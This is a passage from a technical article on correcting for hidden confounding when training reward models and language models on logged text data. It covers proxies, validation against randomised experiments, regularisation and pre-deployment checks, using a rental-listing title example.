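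*Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) presents a method for learning a policy without live training. The method combines two logs, each of which matches a different part of the environment where the policy will run, and uses instruments to correct for the hidden factors. In simulations, the error in the estimated effects fell from about 1.7 with 250 records per log to 0.085 with 16,000. Without the instruments, it stayed near 0.30 however large the logs were. The method also plans for the worst case, but only over the uncertainty that remains after the instruments have removed the confounding, so it does not protect a platform that has no instruments.

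### Using two imperfect traces of the hidden factor

A log may contain traces of a factor it doesn't record. Suppose the platform has no price data, but one language model can predict whether a property was cheap from its old description, and another can do so from last season's guest reviews. Each model is right 80 per cent of the time.

Adjusting for one guess can leave much of the bias in place. If the analyst compares listings with the same review guess, the apparent effect of "affordable" falls from 0.207 to 0.158, but the true effect is −0.025. This kind of adjustment can still improve decisions. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a policy that adjusted for such traces outperformed a standard one in a simulation of medical dosing, especially when confounding was strong.

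Proximal causal inference uses two traces, or proxies, to remove the rest. The method starts by comparing the two guesses.

| Title | Guess from the description | Share that the reviews suggest are cheap | Booking rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the word | Cheap | 0.782 | 0.489 |
| With the word | Luxury | 0.600 | 0.383 |
| Without the word | Cheap | 0.482 | 0.341 |
| Without the word | Luxury | 0.232 | 0.216 |

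1. Among titles with the word, the first two rows differ by 0.182 in the review guess and by 0.106 in the booking rate. Both differences come from the mix of prices, so a rise of 1 in the share goes with a rise of 0.106 / 0.182 = 0.583 in the booking rate.
2. The booking rate with the word is therefore 0.033 + 0.583 × share. The last two rows give 0.100 + 0.500 × share for titles without it.
3. The review guess labels half of all listings as cheap. Putting a share of 0.5 into both formulas gives booking rates of 0.325 and 0.350.

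The difference is −0.025, the correct effect, although the analyst never saw a price or knew how accurate the guesses were. Chen, Bhattacharya and Keith (2024), in *Proximal Causal Inference with Text Data*, set out four conditions for this to work. In the example, they are:

- Among listings at the same price, the two guesses are unrelated.
- Among listings at the same price, the review guess is unrelated to whether the title has the word.
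- Among listings with the same price and the same kind of title, the description guess is unrelated to bookings.
- Both guesses contain enough information about the price.

*ProximalFM* (2026) explains that the two proxies have different roles. One may be directly related to the treatment, and the other may directly affect the outcome. The method therefore still works if an owner habitually writes "affordable" in both the old description and the new title, and if guests read the old reviews before they book. But it fails if the old description is still on the page, because the description could affect bookings. It also fails if last season's guests repeated the description's words in their reviews, because the two guesses would share errors. If the guesses were identical, the estimate would return to 0.158.

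Chen and colleagues advise applying a different language model to each of two separate texts, both written before the treatment. In a simulation with a true effect of 1.3, separate texts gave estimates of 1.304 with one model and 1.343 with two. Using the same text twice gave 1.430 with one model and 1.407 with two.

Chen and colleagues then used real hospital notes and treated a recorded diagnosis, such as heart failure, as unrecorded. Two open language models, FLAN-T5 XXL and OLMo-7B-Instruct, guessed the diagnosis from different kinds of notes. With real notes, using one model gave more biased estimates than using two, possibly because a single model tended to make similar guesses whatever the notes contained. The researchers found no suitable randomised trial, so they simulated the treatments and outcomes. The results show that language models can sometimes produce usable proxies from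 real text, but not that the conditions hold for real treatments.

Chen and colleagues also propose a check on the odds ratio between the two guesses. A ratio near 1 suggests that at least one guess contains little information, and a very high ratio suggests that the guesses share errors. In their experiments, they stopped unless the confidence interval was entirely between 1 and 2. The settings that passed had little bias, but the upper limit would be too strict for the listings, where the two guesses satisfy every condition and have an odds ratio of 4.5 because both are fairly accurate. With equal numbers of cheap and luxury properties, a limit of 2 would reject any two equally accurate guesses that are right more than about 71 per cent of the time. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the right limit depends on the subject.

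If each guess were right only 60 per cent of the time, the difference of 0.182 in the first step would shrink to 0.016, and dividing by such a small number would greatly magnify any sampling error. Jung (2026), in *Proximal Balancing for Causal Effect Estimation under Unmeasured Confounding*, says this kind of calculation is hard to do reliably with many proxies. Jung's alternative method learns a short summary of the proxies and recorded factors that makes the groups comparable, without assigning each proxy a role.

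Analysts have a simpler option if they can find the true value of the hidden factor for some records. *Controlling for Unobserved Confounding with Large Language Model Classification* (2024) predicts patients' smoking status from text, estimates how often the predictions are wrong, and uses that error rate to correct the estimated effect of a heart scan on deaths from sepsis. A rental platform could look up the prices of a few hundred old listings to check the review guess. If the guess was right 80 per cent of the time for both kinds of property, and its errors were unrelated to the titles and bookings, the platform could calculate the effect of −0.025 without the description guess.

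## Checking trained models against experiments

Every correction so far depends on assumptions that researchers cannot confirm from the log. Held-out records share the log's bias, so the decisive test is to score the trained model on comparisons from experiments that randomly assigned the text people saw.

In the listings example, suppose the reward model was trained without prices and prefers any title with "affordable". If we draw one listing with the word and one without it from the log, the first has the higher booking rate in 73 per cent of cases, the lower rate in 11 per cent and the same rate in 16 per cent. The model therefore appears accurate on held-out records. But in an experiment that runs each listing with and without the word in its title, the word makes no difference to the booking rate of cheap listings and lowers that of luxury ones, so the model's preference is never right.

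The simplest score is the share of experimental pairs in which the model prefers the text that won. Small experiments often pick the wrong winner by chance, which limits how high this score can go. If a model ranks 80 per cent of pairs correctly but a fifth of the recorded winners are wrong, its measured accuracy is only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Another measure avoids naming winners:

gain = average over pairs of (outcome of the text the model prefers − outcome of the other text)

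Chance errors in the outcomes tend to cancel over many pairs, as long as the model did not train on those experiments. The trainer can therefore include pairs with close results, which are common when a model chooses among several good candidates.

### The headline study

Loghmani used the Upworthy archive to imitate a log and then check the trained models against experiments. Loghmani kept the 17,682 tests in which only the headline varied, formed every pair of headlines within each test, and dropped the pairs whose click rates did not differ significantly. That left 24,842 pairs for training, 8,395 for validation (choosing the training settings) and 8,387 for the final test. To imitate a log, Loghmani kept only one random headline, with its click rate, from each test in the training set.

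The models came from Pythia, a family of open language models. Each one turned a headline, a summary of the story and its posting date into an embedding. Loghmani then trained a final layer to predict clicks from the embedding.

| | Experimental training | Log training |
|---|---|---|
| Headlines used | 27,745 | 7,285 |
| What the model learned to predict | Which headline in a pair won | The click rate of one headline |
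| AUC on the test pairs, Pythia-12B | 0.82 | 0.74 |

The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1. If the score gaps between headlines follow a bell curve, an AUC of 0.82 corresponds to ranking about 74 per cent of pairs correctly, and an AUC of 0.74 to about 68 per cent.

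The imitation log was therefore clearly useful, even with only about 26 per cent of the training headlines. (The paper's text gives 8,499 headlines for the log, but the 7,285 in its summary table matches the stated percentage.) The difference of 0.08 does not isolate the effect of confounding, because part of it may come from the smaller sample and part from predicting click rates, which also worked less well than comparing headlines for Meta's team. Training a comparison model on 7,285 headlines and a click-rate model on all 27,745 would help separate these explanations.

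A real log could also be more confounded than this one. Upworthy's software assigned visitors to headlines at random, and Loghmani chose at random which headline to keep. In an ordinary log, an editor might give the most promising stories the most carefully written headlines, or an algorithm might show each headline to different people. The study is good evidence that a model can learn something about headlines from a log, but it does not show how much a model would learn from a log confounded in these ways.

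Some of the test answers may also be wrong. The data selection steps listed in Loghmani's appendix don't include removing the Upworthy tests with suspect randomisation. In those tests, a change in the audience could look like a significant difference between headlines, so the significance filter may have kept a disproportionate share of them. The resulting errors were probably unrelated to wording, in which case they lowered both AUCs without favouring either kind of training. Repeating the study without these tests would show how they affected the results.

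### Why ordinary validation chose the wrong setting

Loghmani's final layer used L2 regularisation, which discourages large weights by adding a penalty to the training loss:

loss = prediction error + λ × (sum of squared weights)

A larger penalty λ (lambda) makes the model rely less on the patterns in its training data. Trainers usually choose the λ that gives the lowest error on held-out records. For the log-trained Pythia-12B, that was 18,000, but 50,000 gave the best AUC on the experimental pairs. Models of other sizes also did best with a larger λ than the one that minimized held-out error, and larger models generally needed a larger λ than smaller ones. When Loghmani used the same λ for every size, performance no longer improved steadily with size.

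Vankadara, Rendsburg and colleagues (2022), in *Interpolation and Regularization for Causal Learning*, provide a theoretical explanation. They study linear regression with hidden confounders and define a measure of confounding strength, ζ (zeta). For a single text feature, it reduces to

ζ = (association in the log − causal effect) / association in the log

If ζ is between 0 and 1, estimating the causal effect requires a stronger penalty than predicting new records from the same log. For example, if the raw gap is 0.207 and the true effect is 0.10, ζ is 0.52 and the ideal penalty shrinks the estimate by about half. If ζ is 1 or more, the best penalty is infinite, which means ignoring the log. This happens in the listings example, where the true effect is −0.025 and ζ is 1.12, because zero is closer to −0.025 than any positive estimate is. If ζ is negative, the raw gap is smaller than the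 true effect, and the best penalty is weaker than the one for prediction.

A trainer cannot use the theory to choose λ, because ζ cannot be determined from the log. The theory also concerns errors in predicted outcomes, whereas AUC depends only on how the predictions are ranked. Shrinking every weight by the same proportion would leave the rankings unchanged. L2 regularisation can improve the rankings because it shrinks patterns that vary little in the training data more than others.

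To look for confounding by time, Loghmani compared the model's average prediction for each month with the site's actual click rate that month. The correlation rose under moderate penalties and fell under stronger ones, and the λ that worked best on the experimental pairs was well past the point where the correlation fell. This fits the idea that a strong penalty stops the model from learning the monthly pattern. But the two headlines in a test pair have the same posting date, so much of what the model learned from the date would cancel when it compared them. Loghmani also acknowledges that changes in the editorial team could have caused some of the monthly differences in click rate, which would then partly reflect headline quality.

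Another, simpler explanation is that validation measured how well the model predicted click rates across different stories, while the final test measured how well it ranked headlines for the same story. The best λ could differ between these two tasks even if click rates never changed over time. Either way, the trainer should choose λ on one set of experimental pairs and report performance on another. A few hundred pairs may be enough to choose a single setting, even if they are far too few to train the model.

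### Adjustment against 663 experiments

In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) used 663 advertising experiments on Facebook to test whether adjusting for recorded factors can recover a causal effect, which the headline study did not test. They used each experiment's random control group only to measure the true effect of the ads. To imitate an advertiser who had never run an experiment, they compared people who saw the ads with people who could have seen them but did not.

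To make these groups comparable, they adjusted for over 5,000 user features, including age, interests, recent activity, earlier purchases and Facebook's estimate of how likely each person was to respond. They used double machine learning and an older method, stratified propensity score matching, which divides people into groups with similar estimated probabilities of seeing the ad, then compares outcomes within each group.

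The table shows the median lift, which is the percentage by which the ads increased an outcome among the people who saw them.

| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Propensity score matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle, such as adding an item to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Adjusting with double machine learning gave an estimate closer to the experimental result than the raw comparison did in about four fifths of cases. But it removed at least 80 per cent of the error in only 20 to 42 per cent of cases, depending on the type of outcome. Both methods did better for campaigns aimed at new customers than for those aimed at people who had already dealt with the advertiser.

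Gordon and colleagues think this is more of a "data problem" than a "model problem". Whether someone sees an ad depends on whether they visit Facebook, which other advertisers are bidding at that moment, and how far they scroll. Facebook did not keep all the information used in each auction, and many of the user features dated from the Sunday before the campaign. Someone who started shopping for a tent on Wednesday could look the same in Sunday's data as someone who wasn't shopping for one, yet be far more likely both to see a tent ad and to buy a tent.

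This diagnosis is plausible, but the study could not test it without the missing auction data. Double machine learning also did much better than matching with the same features, so the choice of method matters too. A better method might reduce the error further, although it could not adjust for differences missing from the data.

The figures do not carry over directly to text logs, because the confounders for seeing an ad differ from those for seeing one wording instead of another. A person's activity helps determine whether they see an ad, and active people buy more online anyway. An owner usually chooses a listing's title before any guest arrives, so the main confounders are what the owner knew about the property and its guests. A platform may be able to record most of that. If software chose the title based on a short list of recorded facts, the log could contain everything that influenced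 the choice.

Text is harder in other respects. The difference in effect between two wordings is often smaller than the difference between an ad and no ad, so a smaller bias can reverse it. If an algorithm also decides which text each person sees, the same problem arises as with Facebook's auctions. Recording many features therefore doesn't guarantee that adjustment is reliable, but an organisation that knows exactly how its texts were chosen may do considerably better than these advertisers could.

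### When the right ranking is enough

Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021), in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same*, argue that a good decision does not require an accurate estimate of the effect. A manager choosing between two titles only needs to know which is better. Confounded data can be good enough for this, and bias sometimes makes the right choice easier to find.

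For two texts, A and B, the argument comes down to one equation:

difference in the log = (true effect of A − true effect of B) + (bias of A − bias of B)

The ranking of two phrases is correct unless the worse phrase's bias exceeds the better one's by more than the true difference between their effects. For example, if phrase A raises the booking rate by 0.04 and phrase B raises it by 0.01, the ranking is wrong only if B's bias exceeds A's by more than 0.03.

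| Kind of bias | Bias of A | Bias of B | Log estimate for A | Log estimate for B | Better phrase according to the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same for both | +0.05 | +0.05 | 0.09 | 0.06 | A |
| Larger for the better phrase | +0.04 | +0.01 | 0.08 | 0.02 | A, by a wider margin |
| Smaller for the better phrase | −0.05 | 0 | −0.01 | 0.01 | B |

The last row could describe owners who save their best phrase for rooms that are hard to let. The same reversal happens with luxury listings. Their true booking rate is 0.15 with "affordable" and 0.20 without it, but the log without prices gives 0.461 and 0.255. The bias is 0.311 with the word and 0.055 without it. The difference in bias, 0.257, is about five times the true difference of 0.05, so the worse title appears better.

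A shared bias can also mislead the platform about whether to use either phrase. If each phrase lowered bookings by 0.02 and both estimates had a bias of +0.05, both phrases would appear to raise bookings by 0.03. For that decision, the ranking has to include the option of leaving the title alone, and the estimate for that option may have a different bias.

When the ranking is valid, a large log can be more useful than a small experiment. *Causal Ordering Without Effect Estimation* (2022) shows more generally that more data can then make up for the harm that bias does to a ranking. Suppose an experiment measures the difference of 0.03 between A and B with a standard error of 0.030. It will rank them correctly about 84 per cent of the time. A log with the same bias for both phrases and a standard error of 0.003 will almost always rank them correctly. But if the bias reverses the ranking, as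 in the last row of the table, a log with the same standard error will almost always rank them incorrectly.

Some evidence from advertising supports the argument. In the later study by Gordon and colleagues, last-click conversions, though biased, usually led to the same decisions as experiments. Most of the mistakes were ineffective campaigns that appeared successful. Whether these mistakes are acceptable depends on how much a company loses by repeating a campaign that does not work.

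In *The Amenability Framework*, Fernández-Loría and Loría (2025) explain why ranking people by their predicted probability of buying sometimes also ranks them correctly by an ad's effect. In their model, a person buys if their interest in the product exceeds a threshold, and an ad adds a fixed amount to that interest. The ad therefore changes the decision only for people just below the threshold. If purchase probability follows a logistic curve and the ad adds 0.5 to interest, the probability rises from 1 to 1.6 per cent for one person and from 10 to 15.5 per cent for another. A company that targets the likelier buyer makes the right choice without estimating the ad's effect. This rule fails among people who are already likely to buy, because the ad adds 12 points to a 50 per cent probability but less than 4 to a 90 per cent probability.

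This reasoning applies to choosing which people to target with one message, but a reward model chooses among messages for one listing. The framework also assumes that the intervention generally pushes people in one direction, whereas a word can attract guests to one property and put them off another. The framework could still help a platform decide which listings to rewrite first, if the new titles rarely do harm.

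Hidden confounders are still a problem when a model is trained to produce rankings instead of effect sizes. *Rank-Learner* (2026) ranks people by how much a treatment affects them, and it still assumes that the data contain every confounder.

Eckles replied to Fernández-Loría and Provost that the more important distinction is between estimates that serve one purpose and those that serve many. Reward scores often serve many. Best-of-N sampling uses only their ranking, but in reinforcement learning the size of the gap between scores also matters. With a penalty strength of 0.1, a gap of 0.03 between the scores of two texts multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring one by 1.35, and a gap of 0.06 multiplies them by 1.82. A bias that doubles the gap therefore leaves the ranking intact but makes the language model use the favoured wording more often than the evidence justifies.

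Confounded data can be enough to rank effects correctly, but the log alone does not show whether its biases preserve the ranking or reverse it. Experimental pairs can show which occurs for the kinds of text they contain, even if they don't measure each effect precisely.

### Checking a model before deployment

A trainer who suspects that a feature is confounded can look for it directly in the trained model. The checks below use the word "affordable" in luxury titles as an example, but they work for any feature that a person or program can detect reliably.

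1. **Change only the suspected feature.** Take a few hundred luxury titles written by the model and make two versions of each, one with "affordable" and one without. Compare their average reward scores. If the trainer used DPO, which has no separate reward model, the implied score of a text is β × log(probability after training / probability before training). The difference between the two versions' scores shows how strongly training favoured the word.
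2. **Count the feature before and after training.** Give the starting model and the trained model the same prompts and sampling settings. About 600 titles from each are enough to detect a rise from 10 to 15 per cent reliably. Repeating the training with different random seeds shows whether the rise was a fluke of one run.
3. **Run a small live test.** Randomly assign listings to titles from the old model or the new one, as Meta did with advertisers in its test of AdLlama.

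A model may score the word highly because the word really does attract guests, so the trainer needs an experimental estimate to tell whether the learned preference is confounded. In the example, the price-free reward model adds 0.207 to the score of every luxury title with the word, while an experiment would find a loss of 0.05. The edited titles also have to read naturally, or the scores may reflect clumsy wording.

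A trainer can find features that nobody suspected by comparing the frequencies of all words and formatting marks. In the Monday experiment, Loghmani printed one sample answer from each model, and the DPO model's answer also contained bold text and links, which the supervised model's answer lacked. One answer proves little, but a consistent rise in such formatting across thousands of answers would be worth investigating. A trainer who compares thousands of features should expect some large changes by chance, and should therefore check whether they recur in new outputs.

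The average harm in the live test may be small. When the price-free model raises the share of luxury titles with "affordable" from 10 to 47 per cent, the average booking rate of luxury listings falls by about 0.018. Detecting that reliably takes roughly 7,500 listings per group, if the outcome is whether a listing gets a booking. A more efficient design has both models write a title for every luxury listing first. The platform then randomises only the listings for which the price-free model's title contains "affordable" and the other model's does not. The booking rate of these listings is expected to fall by 0.05, so about 1,000 per group are enough. The result applies only to those listings, and other differences between the two titles may contribute to it.

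Before seeing any results, the trainer should write down which results would stop deployment. Otherwise it is tempting to explain away a bad result, especially after an expensive training run. For the luxury listings, the rules might be as follows.

| Check | Stop if |
|---|---|
| Held-out experimental pairs | Following the model's preferences brings no gain |
| Matched titles | Adding "affordable" raises the average score, although an experiment found that it lowers bookings |
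| Titles before and after training | The share with the word rises by more than 5 percentage points |
| Live test | The 95 per cent confidence interval includes a loss of more than 0.02 in the booking rate |

Under the rule for the live test, the platform waits if the result is uncertain. With 1,000 listings per group, the interval extends about 0.035 on either side of the estimate, so even a harmless model would usually fail. The test needs about 6,300 listings per group to give a harmless model an 80 per cent chance of passing. A platform that cannot run a test of that size could accept a larger possible loss, or release the new model to a small share of listings and keep measuring.

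The limit should also apply separately to each kind of listing. The word "affordable" does no harm to cheap listings, so a fall of 0.018 in the booking rate for luxury listings lowers the platform's overall rate by only 0.009. A rule that allowed an average loss of 0.02 could therefore approve the model even with a very large test.
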